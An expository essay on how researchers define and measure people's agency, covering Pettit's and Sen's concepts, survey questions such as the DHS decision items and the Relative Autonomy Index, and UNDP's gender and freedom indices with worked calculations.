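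Neither of Pettit's conditions covers how a person came to have her preferences. Qizilbash discusses Nora, the wife in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whom Pettit uses as an example of someone with a kindly master. Her husband lets her do almost anything she likes except eat macaroons. Near the end she tells him that he arranged everything to suit his own tastes, and that she came to share them or pretended to. Favour-independence covers the husband's power to restrain her but not his influence on what she wants, which could have outlasted that power if he had given her an income and a house of her own. Begon would add the condition that people form their preferences without coercion, knowing the relevant facts and after careful thought. That is reasonable, but an interviewer can hardly check it in a ten-minute doorstep survey.

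### Four warm flats

An invented example shows how much the choice between these definitions affects a result. Four tenants each want their flat warm in the morning but not in the evening, and all four flats are warm in the morning.

- **Own choice.** The tenant sets her own thermostat, and nobody can override it.
- **Faithful proxy.** A caretaker heats each flat at the hours the tenant asks for, and the tenants can replace him if he ignores them.
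- **Kindly master.** The landlord controls the boiler. He asks the tenant which hours she would like and always provides them, but he can stop whenever he wants.
- **Provider that would have done the same anyway.** A heating company warms the whole district in the morning because fuel is cheaper then, and it takes no requests.

| Arrangement | Warm when she wants it | Direct control | Content-independence | Favour-independence |
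|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own choice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Faithful proxy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kindly master | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Provider that would have done the same anyway | Yes | No | No | No |

The last "No" applies even though the company isn't doing the tenant a favour, because favour-independence requires her preference to prevail, and here it has no effect. If evening fuel became cheaper, she would have cold mornings and no way to object.

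Suppose a researcher asks each tenant, "Is your flat warm when you want it to be?" All four say yes, so the researcher can't use their answers to tell the arrangements apart. Asking again every winter would not help as long as nothing changed. If the tenants took jobs that made them want warm evenings instead, only the heating company's customer would no longer have a warm flat when they wanted one. If the landlord sold the building to someone less kind, the new owner might ignore the wishes of his tenant.

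Suppose a city has 400 such tenants, a hundred in each arrangement, all equally warm. The researcher could report any of four figures for the share who get their way over the heating. If she measures satisfaction, the figure is 100 per cent, and if she measures direct control, it is 25 per cent. If she requires only that the heating follow whatever the tenant prefers, which is close to Sen's idea of effective power, it is 75 per cent, because the kindly landlord's tenants count. If she also requires Pettit's favour-independence, it falls to 50 per cent.

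A question about direct control would also group the caretaker's tenants with the heating company's customers, since neither group touches a thermostat, even though only the caretaker's tenants can change their heating. To separate all four arrangements, the researcher needs to know who sets the hours, what would happen if the tenant wanted different ones, and whether anyone could stop listening to the tenant without consequences. The researcher would need the same information if the provider were an AI-run system.

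Virtual control can't be detected by watching outcomes alone. Suppose the heating company is a cooperative owned by the tenants, who can vote each year to change the hours. Nobody has ever proposed a change, because mornings suit almost everyone and the fuel is cheap. An outsider watching the boilers would see the same thing she saw at the ordinary company. But these tenants have effective power as a group, provided that the vote is real and the managers would obey it. She would find evidence of this in the cooperative's rules and in what happened after past votes.

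The one practical advantage of direct control is that anyone can see who turns the dial. Effective power depends on what would happen in circumstances that may never arise, and the people involved may guess wrongly. The tenant, for example, may sincerely believe that the landlord would never go back on his word. Even so, effective power with both of Pettit's conditions is the better main measure, because under a measure of direct control, relying on any good caretaker, doctor or elected council would count as a loss of agency.

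Surveys should still ask separately about direct control when doing the thing oneself is part of the goal. Cohen allowed that it sometimes doesn't matter much whether a person brings about a result herself. That is surely true of heating, but usually not of bringing up a child. A mother who wants to raise her daughter herself doesn't get what she wants from a nanny who follows every instruction perfectly. If a survey asked only whether the girl was growing up as her mother wished, the mother could truthfully answer yes, and the survey would miss that she wasn't raising her daughter herself.

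## Writing questions that measure a person's agency

Researchers often try to measure agency without asking about it directly. In her 2008 review, Alkire found that by far the most common measures recorded things a person presumably needs in order to act, such as literacy, a radio, a job, good health, membership of an organisation, or land and tools. Interviewers can establish these quickly. Interviewers using the International Food Policy Research Institute's *Project-Level Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index* (2022) ask people whether they own items ranging from farmland to mobile phones, but they also ask about decisions.

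*Measuring Empowerment in Practice*, a World Bank working paper (Alsop and Heinsohn 2005), defines agency as the ability to envisage options and choose among them. It uses seven kinds of asset as indicators of agency, including money, education, information and social ties. An educated person, for example, often has better access to information and can sometimes picture more alternatives.

People with the same assets can differ widely in agency. Alkire imagines two people with equal land and tools. One loves farming and hopes to die on the land, while the other wants to play the guitar in the city and stays only because his parents are old. Counting their tools would score them equally, although only one of them can do the work he or she wants. Sen objected to income as a measure for the same reason. Hanmer and Klugman (2016), in *Exploring Women's Agency and Empowerment in Developing Countries*,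 make the same point about schooling, since a degree may not give a woman the same agency in Qatar as in Australia. Agency can also grow while assets stay the same. A wife may gain more say because her husband fell ill, or because the couple found that a different division of roles suited them better.

The most damaging problem is that many of these proxies are also standard measures of poverty. According to Alkire, the country studies that accompanied Alsop and Heinsohn's review used literacy and income to reflect agency in Ethiopia, Nepal and Honduras. Suppose a programme gives every household a cash grant, and a researcher uses household income to measure both poverty and agency. Measured agency will rise exactly as measured poverty falls, even if the men collect all the money and their wives lose some of their say. The researcher could not have got any other result, so the result is no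 evidence that agency helps people out of poverty.

Alsop and Heinsohn wrote that there was plenty of data linking assets and institutions to development outcomes but very little that measured empowerment directly, so its effect on those outcomes remained a hypothesis. Schooling may well be a cause of agency. Hanmer and Klugman found that completing secondary school had consistently large positive associations with their measures of women's agency, but they could find this only because they had measured schooling and agency separately.

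### One ladder for a whole life

A more direct method is to ask people how much power they have. In *Moving Out of Poverty*, a study by Narayan and Petesch, interviewers asked people to imagine a ten-step ladder, with those who are "completely powerless and without rights" on the lowest step and those with a lot of power and rights on the highest. Respondents said which step they were on and which they had been on ten years earlier.

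If a woman says "step six", the researcher does not know whether she was thinking of her husband, her boss, the government or a rough average of all three. Alkire points out that a woman can be fully empowered as a wife and mother, shut out of paid work by custom, newly able to vote and afraid to travel alone. She may think of herself as a citizen just before an election and as a worker at harvest time, so her answer may change within a year. The comparison with ten years ago is even harder to interpret, because a woman who has since learnt what her rights are may place herself lower today than she would have then.

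Alkire recommends asking separate questions about each area of life instead of using one number, because she reports that evidence has cast doubt on whether agency in one area carries over to others. The research centre she leads, the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative (OPHI), wrote its survey module this way. It gives the example of someone who leads a prayer group but has no say in major household decisions because her husband does not let her (OPHI 2012). The centre warned that this module was the hardest one for interviewers, and told them to fill it in themselves, slowly, before trying it on anyone else.

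### Who decides, and who could

The best-known questions about separate areas come from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), national household surveys that began in 1984. A typical one is "Who usually makes decisions about healthcare for yourself?", and a married woman can answer that she does, her husband does, they decide together or someone else does. Other questions cover her own earnings, her husband's earnings, major purchases, daily purchases and visits to family. The great advantage of the DHS is its coverage, which let Hanmer and Klugman use data from 58 countries that are home to almost 80 per cent of the women in the developing world.

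The questions have good coverage, but the answers are less reliable. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that helped run a roundtable on measuring women's empowerment, reported that more than half the researchers there had used such questions. Several disliked them because the word "usually" makes people guess at a general pattern, and one complained that the questions "don't pass the 'Can I answer my own survey question?' test".

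According to slides published by the National Academies, Annan and colleagues (2019) surveyed the answers of 71,274 couples in 23 African countries and found that in 47.5 per cent of them, the husband and wife gave different answers about who makes decisions. On major purchases, 26.4 per cent of couples agreed that they decided jointly, 24.5 per cent agreed that the husband decided, and 1.6 per cent agreed that the wife did. In another 13.6 per cent, the husband said they decided jointly while the wife said he decided. Either spouse might be right, or they might have been thinking of different purchases.

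It's also unclear how to score the answer "jointly". Imago Global Grassroots' *Concepts and Measures of Agency Empowerment and Related Issues* (2022) raises the question of whether a woman has to decide alone to count as empowered. Always ranking sole decisions above joint ones would be a mistake in places like Bangladesh, where, according to *Measuring Autonomy* (Vaz, Alkire and colleagues, 2019), people interviewed described empowerment as something a family has, which includes being able to work well together.

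The answer "my husband decides" doesn't show whether a woman could make the decision herself if she wanted to. One woman may have handed the shopping to her husband because it bores her, while another would be shouted at if she tried to do it. Alsop and Heinsohn therefore proposed a follow-up for every decision in which the respondent takes no part: "if you wished to make decisions with respect to X, could you?" The first woman would say yes and the second no. Some later surveys offer a scale of answers, with "to a very high degree" at the top. In the Bangladesh survey that Vaz and colleagues used, a woman counts as having a say if she makes the decision herself or feels that she could do so to at least a medium extent.

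This short follow-up is the only question so far that can detect virtual control, like the café owner's over her bread order, but it needs careful wording. IFPRI's interviewers ask whether "you or anyone in your household" could take a loan "if you wanted to". A woman whose husband can borrow freely but would never let her do so could truthfully say yes. The interviewers then ask who made the decision about any loan in the past year, which doesn't help if nobody took one.

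Even when a follow-up is well worded, people have to predict something that may never have happened. A wife who says she "could" may mean that nobody could stop her, or that her husband is easy-going and would probably allow it, in which case her say depends on his favour. An interviewer could ask about the last time the two of them disagreed and what happened next. If they have never disagreed, that is worth recording too, because her "yes" is then only a prediction.

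J-PAL, a research network that evaluates social programmes, describes another way to find out whose wishes count. Its researchers wanted to measure young women's freedom to move around, so they asked whether a girl could travel alone to a list of places, including some that benefited only her. A family may let its daughter go to market because it needs rice. If she can also make a trip that only she cares about, her own preference is more likely to be the reason she goes. The drawback was that nobody could compare the results with data on women's mobility elsewhere.

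None of these questions measures whether the decision had any effect. Alsop and Heinsohn split empowerment into having a choice, using it and getting the result. They give the example of a woman in Benin who wanted to send her daughters to school. A researcher would ask whether there is a school, whether the mother makes the decision, and whether her daughters attend. Her husband and the teachers thought girls' schooling was a poor investment, so a researcher who recorded only that she had "decided" would have learned little about her power.

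### Confidence in oneself, in others and in the group

Alkire looked for questions about results in the work of the psychologist Albert Bandura, who studied people's belief that they can do what a situation requires, which he called perceived self-efficacy. His respondents rate how certain they are that they can do something. To get used to giving graded answers, they practice by rating whether they could lift an object weighing 5 pounds, 10, 20, and so on up to 1,000.

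Bandura distinguished personal efficacy from proxy and collective efficacy, which both come closer to Sen's effective power. Proxy efficacy is a person's confidence that she can get someone with expertise or influence to act for her. Collective efficacy is people's confidence in what they can do together. Bandura held that researchers can't calculate it by adding up individual scores, because talented people may work badly as a team.

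A survey of families who want their food depot moved could include one question of each kind. The personal question could be "How sure are you that you could carry the sacks to a better site yourself?" The proxy question could be "How sure are you that you could get the relief officer to move the depot?" The collective question could be "How sure are you that the families here, acting together, could get the depot moved?" A widow with a bad back might answer "not at all" to the first and "quite sure" to the other two, so she would be classified as powerless if the survey included only the first. When Alkire wrote, researchers measuring agency were not using Bandura's proxy and collective scales.

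The weakness of the scales is that they record people's beliefs about their power, which may be wrong. The widow may be confident in the officer only because the present one is kind, and she may lose that confidence when he is transferred. Her neighbours may underestimate their power because they have never complained to anyone. If each family is asked only about the site it now prefers, the answers can't show whether the officer would have followed a different preference. Alkire also wanted objective indicators of effective power. For the depot, these might include how many requests the officer received last year and how many he acted on.

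### Reasons for acting: the Relative Autonomy Index

The discussion so far concerns what people can do in areas that a researcher chose. Alkire defines ability as being able to act on what one is presumed to have reason to value, such as taking a child to hospital or going alone to the next town. She separates it from autonomy, which is acting on what one does value. The two usually go together, but a person who has the right to vote may use it only because a militia is watching, and so have ability without autonomy. Alkire wants both measured because no single indicator can cover both halves of "value and have reason to value".

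Her preferred measure of autonomy is the Relative Autonomy Index (RAI), a score of how far a person acts from her own values rather than from coercion or social pressure. It comes from self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, who arranged motives along a line from controlled to self-directed. For example, someone may exercise because her partner will be upset if she doesn't (external motivation), because her friends would think poorly of her (introjected), because she thinks it matters for her health (identified), because she sees herself as a person who exercises (integrated), or because she enjoys it (intrinsic).

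Vaz and colleagues merged the last three into one "autonomous" motive, which left three questions for each area of life. Respondents rate each motive from 1 ("never true") to 4 ("always true"). The weights follow the motives' places on the line, with the most controlled motive counting most heavily against the score:

RAI = (3 × autonomous) − (2 × external) − (1 × introjected)

The highest possible score is 12 − 2 − 1 = 9, for a person who always acts on her own values and never from either kind of pressure. The lowest is 3 − 8 − 4 = −9. Because the weights add up to zero, anyone who gives the same answer to all three questions scores 0. This keeps people who tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out from distorting the index.

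The formula can also be written as 2 × (autonomous − external) + (autonomous − introjected). The score compares a person's own reasons with each kind of pressure, giving double weight to the comparison with rewards and punishments.

Rina and Salma are invented neighbours who both keep hens. Rina's husband loses his temper if she neglects her hens, but nobody would punish Salma for neglecting hers.

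| "Your actions with respect to livestock are motivated by ..." | Weight | Rina's answer | Rina's points | Salma's answer | Salma's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| avoiding punishment or gaining reward (external) | −2 | 4 | −8 | 1 | −2 |
| avoiding blame, or being well spoken of (introjected) | −1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| your own values or interests (autonomous) | +3 | 3 | +9 | 3 | +9 |
| **RAI** | | | **−1** | | **5** |

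Watching the two women feed their hens would not reveal a difference between them. A DHS-style question might not either, since both could say that they make the decisions about their birds. They also value the work equally, but their RAI scores are six points apart, on opposite sides of zero, entirely because of the threat Rina faces.

The same answers can have a more innocent explanation, because the first question combines avoiding punishment with gaining reward. A woman who keeps hens for the egg money, with nobody pressing her, might answer 4, 2, 3 and score −1. Vaz and colleagues suggested that future studies separate economic motives from social coercion. Until studies do so, a negative score for paid work or farming could reflect a bullying husband or just a need for cash. Researchers should publish the three answers beside the total, because different answers can produce the same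 sum. A woman who answers 3, 1, 4 scores 5, like Salma, though she fears punishment or wants a reward much more often than Salma does.

A more serious gap is that interviewers ask these questions only of people who take part in decisions in the relevant area. Of the nearly 5,500 women in the Bangladesh survey, 5,168 have a score for minor household spending, but only 1,525 have one for protecting themselves from violence. The average score for protection from violence therefore leaves out the women who have no say in it, who may well have the least agency. Vaz and colleagues also doubted whether the weighted score means the same thing for men and women, because the motives were related differently in the two groups.

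### What the 2008 audit found, and what has changed

In her review, Alkire counted over thirty definitions of empowerment and hundreds of indicators. Judged against Sen's account, they focused much more on direct control than on effective power, and much more on the goals designers presumed than on the goals people held. They also left out commitments to anyone beyond the respondent's own family and community. Narayan and Petesch, for instance, defined agency as people's ability to "further their own interests". That definition makes sense in a study of how poor people escape poverty, but it leaves out someone who wants to save a rainforest, support hip-hop or care for orphans.

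Researchers have made the most progress in correcting the bias towards control. Large surveys now include the "if you wished" follow-up, and newer scales ask about confidence in getting results. The World Bank's *Measuring agency in lower-income settings* describes four such scales, which researchers tested with more than 38,000 people in six African countries. One asks farmers how confident they are of identifying the best crops to plant or finding transport to market. Another covers earning a living and control over economic decisions, and the other two cover setting goals and whether people think they control what happens to them. The farmers' answers grouped by type of task, with planting separate from supervising labour and from dealing with markets, which supports asking about each area separately. Five-point answers also worked better than three-point ones and were no harder to understand.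 But these scales cover a person's own efforts and outlook and would not show whether an official, a landlord or a council would act on her wishes, so most of effective power remains unmeasured.

The RAI only partly fixes the problem of asking about goals people actually hold. It draws on people's own reasons, but the Bangladesh researchers still chose the thirteen areas to ask about. Their list is wider than the DHS one and includes religious faith and family planning, but a respondent whose main ambition is to open a village library would have no place to mention it. Interviewers could ask people to name one thing they had tried to bring about in the past year, whether for themselves or anyone else, and then ask about decisions, results and reasons for that goal. The answers would be harder to compare across countries, as with J-PAL's trips, so this question should supplement a fixed list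 rather than replace it. Dropping the list would also risk missing areas such as employment. Alkire observes that treating agency over employment as unimportant means accepting, in effect, that a government or landowner may force people into jobs.

Goals for other people have had the least attention. The Bangladesh survey includes a nine-step ladder of influence in the community and a question about whether someone like the respondent can change things there if she wants to, with five answers from "No, not at all" to "Yes, very easily". Both reach beyond the household, but the changes may also benefit the respondent, as when a woman gets a new well dug for her village and drinks from it too. Questions about distant strangers would be harder to answer, because people may not know what power they have. Alkire imagines someone who feels bad about a problem but does nothing, thinking "what can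 one person do?"

### When people's goals have adapted

These questions mislead mainly when people have come to value a life they cannot change, and better wording will not fix that. When Alkire and her colleagues asked women in the Indian state of Kerala about their household duties, most of them deeply valued the work as part of being a good and responsible woman. The interviewers and researchers were uneasy because the women's values might have adapted to their circumstances. The women had little chance of avoiding housework, and local ideas of decency and honour required it.

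The RAI can't settle this, and used alone it can show change in the wrong direction. Suppose a woman who has fully accepted her duties answers 1, 2, 4. She scores 8, one point below the maximum. Her neighbour does the same work and is just as unlikely to escape it, but she resents it and answers 3, 3, 2, for a score of −3. A programme that encouraged women to question the arrangement might move some of them from the first set of answers towards the second, and an evaluator who looked only at the RAI would report that the programme had harmed their autonomy.

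The introjected motive is meant to capture social pressure, but it does so only while a person still feels the pressure as coming from outside. Vaz and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation of their data, that women in Bangladesh tend to internalize society's norms and "make them their own". They also note that many of these women find identity and satisfaction in belonging to a family. A high autonomy score fits both descriptions, and an outsider who assumes the first may be refusing to believe what a woman says about her own life.

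This problem also affects measures other than the RAI. Sen argued against happiness as a measure partly because of adaptive preferences. Burchardt (2009), in *Agency Goals, Adaptation and Capability Sets*, argues that the objection applies equally to any measure based on how far people achieve their agency goals, because deprived people may also learn to aim lower. She illustrates this with data from the 1970 British Cohort Study on young people's educational and occupational aspirations at sixteen and the occupations they had reached by twenty-six.

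A hypothetical case of two equally able girls shows the distortion. One grows up among professionals, hopes to be a surgeon and becomes a nurse. The other has never met anyone who went to university, hopes for a job in a shop and gets one. A measure of goals achieved would count the second girl as a success and the first as a failure, even though the first had far more options. But a modest goal does not prove adaptation. In a note, Burchardt cites research on other reasons why young people, particularly from lower social classes, may value not going on to higher education.

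Her remedy is to assess both the options a person had when she formed her goals and the options she has for pursuing them. Conradie and Robeyns (2013), in *Aspirations and human development interventions*, agree that aspirations can adapt to bad circumstances and unjust social structures. They think development programmes can address this through the way people form and voice them. That may well help the participants, but a survey team usually arrives after people have formed their goals.

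The team can ask whether people could change what they do, as well as why they do it. The woman in Kerala who says she values her household duties could also be asked whether she could do less of them if she wished, and what would happen if she tried. If she could, and knows other women who have, her high RAI is fairly good evidence of autonomy. If she could not, the score shows that she is at peace with the arrangement, but not that she is free to change it. Adaptation affects her answers to these questions less than it affects her RAI, because they don't depend on her wanting a change. She may still misjudge her chances if she has never seen anyone try.

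For the two girls, an interviewer would have to record which courses and jobs were within their reach at sixteen, and whether anyone had told them so, before asking them at twenty-six whether they got what they wanted.

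## National indices that separated agency from well-being, and one that merged them

Surveys that ask people what they could change usually cover one country or programme at a time. A national index has to rank most of the world's countries, so its designers rely mainly on figures that governments and international agencies already collect, such as life expectancy or seats in parliament. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published the best-known indices of this kind since 1990. It left agency out at first, later created a separate index for women's agency, and in 2010 combined agency and well-being in a single index.

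### The Human Development Index leaves freedom out

UNDP launched the Human Development Index (HDI) in its first Human Development Report in 1990. The report's opening chapter, *Defining and Measuring Human Development*, describes human development as enlarging people's choices. It treats three choices as essential because other opportunities depend on them: a long and healthy life, knowledge, and the resources for a decent standard of living.

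The index used life expectancy, adult literacy and income per head. UNDP took the logarithm of income because an extra dollar helps richer people less. For each indicator, it set a worst value and a target. For life expectancy, these were 42 years, the lowest national figure in 1987, and 78 years, Japan's figure. A country at 60 years was halfway between them, so its "deprivation" was 0.5. UNDP averaged the three deprivations and subtracted the result from 1 to get the country's score.

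UNDP wrote in the same chapter that any index of human development should give adequate weight to freedom. It left freedom out of its own index because nobody had a simple measure of free elections, an uncensored press and the rule of law, and because too many indicators would make the index harder to understand. It also suggested that the index already captured some freedom indirectly, because government oppression that made people less creative and productive would lower income or literacy. Within a year, UNDP had figures to check this against.

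### The freedom indices of 1991 and 1992

In its 1991 report, UNDP published a separate Human Freedom Index for 88 countries, based on the work of Charles Humana. He had drawn forty criteria from United Nations conventions and treaties. They included the right to travel abroad, freedom from torture, independent trade unions, and multiparty elections by secret ballot. Humana had graded violations from minor to total, but UNDP gave a country one point for each freedom it guaranteed and none for each it violated. Sweden and Denmark scored highest, with 38 points, and Iraq scored zero.

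UNDP found that countries with a high HDI also tended to rank high on freedom, but the exceptions were large.

| Country | HDI, 1990 | Freedoms guaranteed in 1985, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia | 0.920 | 6 |
| Soviet Union | 0.908 | 3 |
| Singapore | 0.879 | 11 |
| Costa Rica | 0.876 | 31 |
| Botswana | 0.524 | 26 |
| Senegal | 0.189 | 23 |

Singapore and Costa Rica had almost the same HDI, although Costa Rica guaranteed nearly three times as many freedoms. The HDI and freedom data come from different years, and Czechoslovakia had held free elections by 1990. Even so, the Soviet Union's HDI of 0.908 is hard to reconcile with the idea that oppression would show up in income or literacy figures.

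The Human Freedom Index was only a rough measure of agency. Its forty criteria included torture, which damages well-being as well as agency. Most of the criteria concerned what a government permits, but people who can vote freely may still find that no government does what they want. Because the criteria counted equally, a country lost as many points for keeping the death penalty as for abolishing elections.

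UNDP called merging the two indices "the next logical step" but gave two practical reasons for waiting. First, nobody had systematically updated Humana's figures since 1985, although UNDP knew that 18 of the countries had since moved towards greater freedom. Second, political freedom is volatile. UNDP wrote that a military coup would cause a sudden drop in the index even though many aspects of life might stay the same. UNDP presented this as a technical obstacle, but it is a good argument for never merging the indices. After a coup, people may be as healthy and literate as before, and a reader needs to see both that and the loss of freedom.

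The ranking also caused political problems. In *U.N. Report Links World Poverty to Lack of Freedom* (1991), the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, claimed that poor countries were shocked to find themselves at the bottom. UNDP opened its chapter on *Political freedom and human development* (1992) by warning that without the freedom to choose, human development "becomes a mockery". The Heritage Foundation complained, in *U.N. Report Backtracks on Link Between Freedom and Development* (1992), that UNDP had watered down the index. UNDP then stopped publishing a freedom index. The difficulties it had described in 1991 would be reason enough. Offended governments may have been another reason, but the Heritage Foundation was a hostile source, and its complaint does not prove that those governments forced the change.

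### Two gender indices side by side

In 1995 UNDP introduced two indices of inequality between women and men. The Gender-related Development Index measured well-being, and the Gender Empowerment Measure measured participation and power. These two indices were the closest UNDP came to capturing Sen's distinction in a pair of national figures.

| | Gender-related Development Index | Gender Empowerment Measure |
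|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | How well women and men live | Who takes part in economic and political decisions |
| **Non-income components** | Life expectancy; literacy and school enrolment | Seats in parliament; senior, managerial and professional posts |
| **Income component** | Women's and men's earned income | Women's and men's earned income |

The first index lowered the HDI for inequality between the sexes by pulling each average towards the group that did worse. If men scored 0.8 on education and an equal number of women scored 0.4, the country scored 0.53 instead of the ordinary average of 0.6. The second index applied a similar penalty to posts and seats.

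With two separate indices, a government could not use a gain in women's schooling to hide a loss of their power. If girls' enrolment rose while women lost seats in parliament, the first index would rise and the second would fall.

The weak point was income, which made up a third of each index. The economists Stephan Klasen and Dana Schüler were among those who criticised the income terms. If women's wages rose and nothing else changed, both indices improved, even though no woman had gained a seat or more influence over decisions. A study that used the two indices to test whether empowered women live better would have found a connection partly because UNDP had included income in both. The same problem arises when a researcher uses household income to measure both poverty and agency.

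Even without the income term, the Gender Empowerment Measure would have covered a narrow group. Hicks (2004), in *Inequalities, Agency, and Well-being*, points out that leadership posts, which almost no women outside the elite can reach, made up two-thirds of the index. The income term included poorer women, but only through a national average. If a farm labourer who needed her husband's permission to see a doctor gained the right to go alone, the score would not change.

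Women's share of seats in parliament also measures direct control by a few women. Those members may give other women effective power if they act on what those women want, but the share of seats does not show whether they do. A parliament might respond to women's votes or ignore them, however many of its members are women.

Hicks wants an index that responds most to people who start with little power. He warns against following the poorest fifth of women over time, because women who gain agency tend to leave that group, and the group's figure would then miss their progress. Giving more weight to the least powerful members of the whole population avoids this. The designers would still have to decide which decisions to count. Hicks cites a study from Egypt, reported by the economist Naila Kabeer, in which men typically decided whether a couple would use contraception, and the woman could choose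 the method if the answer was yes. An index that counted women's decisions would include her choice of method, although her husband had already made the important choice.

### The Gender Inequality Index puts them in one number

UNDP took the opposite approach in 2010. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2010* (2010) introduced the Gender Inequality Index, which runs from 0, where women and men fare equally, to 1, where one sex does as badly as possible. It has five indicators in three dimensions:

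- **Reproductive health:** maternal deaths per 100,000 live births, and births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 19.
- **Empowerment:** each sex's share of seats in parliament, and the share of each with at least some secondary education.
- **Labour market:** the share of each sex in the labour force.

The index first merges agency and well-being within its empowerment dimension, which combines schooling with parliamentary seats. Schooling may help a woman gain power, but it is also part of her well-being and is included in the HDI.

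UNDP wanted a single figure to show how far gender inequality erodes a country's human development, as it explains in its answers to common questions about the index. The formula also penalises overlapping disadvantages, so a country scores worse when women do badly in health, power and work at once. Two separate indices would not reflect that overlap.

#### An invented country

Suppose a country has 100 maternal deaths per 100,000 births, and women hold 30 per cent of the seats in parliament. Better hospitals then cut maternal deaths to 25, but a change in the voting system reduces women's share of seats to 15 per cent. Adolescent births stay at 20 per 1,000, secondary education at 80 per cent for both sexes, and labour force participation at 50 per cent for women and 70 per cent for men.

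The formula in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025) gives each sex a score. With percentages written as fractions, the scores are:

Women = ∛[√(10 ÷ maternal deaths × 1 ÷ adolescent births) × √(seats × schooling) × participation]

Men = ∛[1 × √(seats × schooling) × participation]

Men have no maternal mortality, so the formula sets their health term to 1. UNDP then takes the harmonic mean of the women's and men's scores, an average that is closer to the lower score. It also calculates a reference standard by averaging women and men within each dimension before combining the dimensions. To get the index, UNDP divides the harmonic mean by the reference standard and subtracts the result from 1.

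| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women's health term | 0.071 | 0.141 |
| Women's empowerment term | 0.490 | 0.346 |
| Women's score | 0.259 | 0.290 |
| Men's score | 0.806 | 0.833 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.392 | 0.431 |
| Reference standard | 0.584 | 0.585 |
| **Gender Inequality Index** | **0.33** | **0.26** |

A lower figure is better, so the country appears to have become more equal even though women lost half their seats. Because the index takes square roots, a fourfold improvement doubled the women's health term, while the loss of half their seats reduced their empowerment term by only 29 per cent.

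The loss of seats alone would have worsened the index from 0.33 to 0.37, while the change in maternal mortality alone would have improved it to 0.22. The published figure of 0.26 combines the two effects, and a reader who saw only that figure could not recover either of them. Even if women's share of seats fell to 6 per cent, the index would still be slightly better than at the start.

The exact figures depend on a scaling choice. UNDP's 2010 technical notes gave the formula with 1 divided by maternal deaths, where the current version has 10 divided by maternal deaths. Under the earlier formula, the invented country moves from 0.50 to 0.44, so it still seems to improve. UNDP says the 10 is needed because it treats every country with 10 or fewer deaths as having exactly 10. Without the adjustment, even the safest country could score no more than a tenth for maternal health. The change considerably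 affects the level of the index, taking Brazil from 0.632 in UNDP's 2010 worked example to about 0.49 on the same data.

#### What perfect equality would score

The demographer Iñaki Permanyer criticised the index for mixing two kinds of indicator. The indicators for parliamentary seats, schooling and work compare women with men, whereas those for maternal deaths and adolescent births cover only women and depend heavily on a country's wealth. Poor countries therefore tend to score worse on gender inequality partly because they have worse hospitals.

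The formula supports his point. Suppose that women in the invented country held half the seats and had the same schooling as men, and that 60 per cent of each sex were in the labour force, while maternal deaths stayed at 100 and adolescent births at 20. The index would be 0.28, which is worse than the 0.26 the country gets when women hold 15 per cent of the seats and have much safer births.

Preventable deaths in childbirth are arguably an injustice to women, even though there is no male rate to compare them with. That is a good reason to publish maternal mortality prominently, but it does not justify letting a fall in maternal mortality offset a loss of seats.

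Women's loss of parliamentary seats can also be hard to see in a rich country's score. In UNDP's 2025 example, Germany scores 0.057, close to perfect equality, although women hold only 35 per cent of the seats. Repeating the calculation with half that share gives about 0.09. A reader would probably not guess from that score alone that men held about five-sixths of the seats.

UNDP came close to acknowledging the difference between seats and influence when it dealt with parliaments that had no women. A geometric mean multiplies scores together and takes a root, so it is zero if any score is zero. In 2010 UNDP therefore entered 0.1 per cent for countries with no women in parliament, and added that these countries "do have some kind of political influence by women". That is plausible, since women may vote, organise or persuade. But the 0.1 per cent is there to make the arithmetic work, and it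 would be the same whether women had considerable influence outside parliament or almost none.

### Would a better formula help?

In 2010 UNDP also replaced the ordinary average in the HDI with a geometric mean, because critics had objected that under the old method a gain in one dimension could fully make up for a loss in another. According to Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, this was arguably the most significant innovation in that year's report.

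The change limits this kind of trade without ending it. In the earlier example of ten capabilities, a drop in control from 60 to 20 left the ordinary average unchanged because four other scores rose by ten points each. If all ten scores start at 60, the geometric mean falls to about 57, but it would fall by the same amount if all ten scores slipped by about three points. A harsher formula could make the total fall further, but it still would not show that people had lost control and gained something else.

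### The indices since 2010

UNDP's annual report no longer includes the Gender Empowerment Measure, but it does include a Gender Development Index, which UNDP now calculates more simply, by dividing women's HDI by men's. Ecuador's figure for 2023 was 0.998, because women scored 0.776 and men 0.777 on health, education and estimated income. The index does not measure political power, so it would stay at 0.998 if every woman in Ecuador's parliament lost her seat. The report therefore has one gender index for well-being and another that merges well-being with agency, but none for agency alone. UNDP has also reported survey answers about how much control people feel they have over their lives.

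In 2023 UNDP and UN Women, the United Nations body for gender equality, published another pair of indices, which divide the subject differently from the 1995 pair. The Women's Empowerment Index measures how women are doing in absolute terms, and the Global Gender Parity Index compares them with men. Both cover health, education, work and finance, and decision-making, and the Women's Empowerment Index also covers freedom from violence.

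This division answers Permanyer's complaint by keeping figures about women alone in a separate index from comparisons between the sexes. But it does not separate agency from well-being, since each index still combines health with decision-making. In the Women's Empowerment Index, better access to family planning could offset lost seats, much as safer childbirth does in the Gender Inequality Index. Someone who wants to track women's power with either index should report its decision-making indicators on their own.

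### Agency is missing from most poverty indices

Multidimensional poverty indices count the ways in which a household is deprived. The global index uses ten indicators, none of which concerns agency. Nutrition and child mortality measure health, years of schooling and school attendance measure education, and electricity, sanitation, drinking water, housing, cooking fuel and assets measure the standard of living. Each of these three dimensions has a weight of one-third, and UNDP counts a household as poor if its weighted deprivations add up to at least one-third of the total.

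National poverty indices rarely measure agency. MPPN, a network of policymakers working on multidimensional poverty, reviewed 42 indices, including official national ones and indices of child poverty. Only six had indicators even "somewhat related" to agency and voice, and those indicators might not measure them well. Alkire had called agency one of the "missing dimensions" of poverty data in 2007, more than a decade before the review.

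According to the review, the problem is the lack of a short, comparable set of questions. The review compared the available measures on length, how well researchers had validated them, whether they make sense in every country, and whether a low score reflects a lack of something essential to escaping poverty. The four best were say in household decisions, self-efficacy, the Relative Autonomy Index and attitudes to partner violence. Questions about group membership took too long, and freedom of movement is more relevant in some places than others. Even the chosen measures would probably have to cover only one to three areas of life, such as decisions about money and time.

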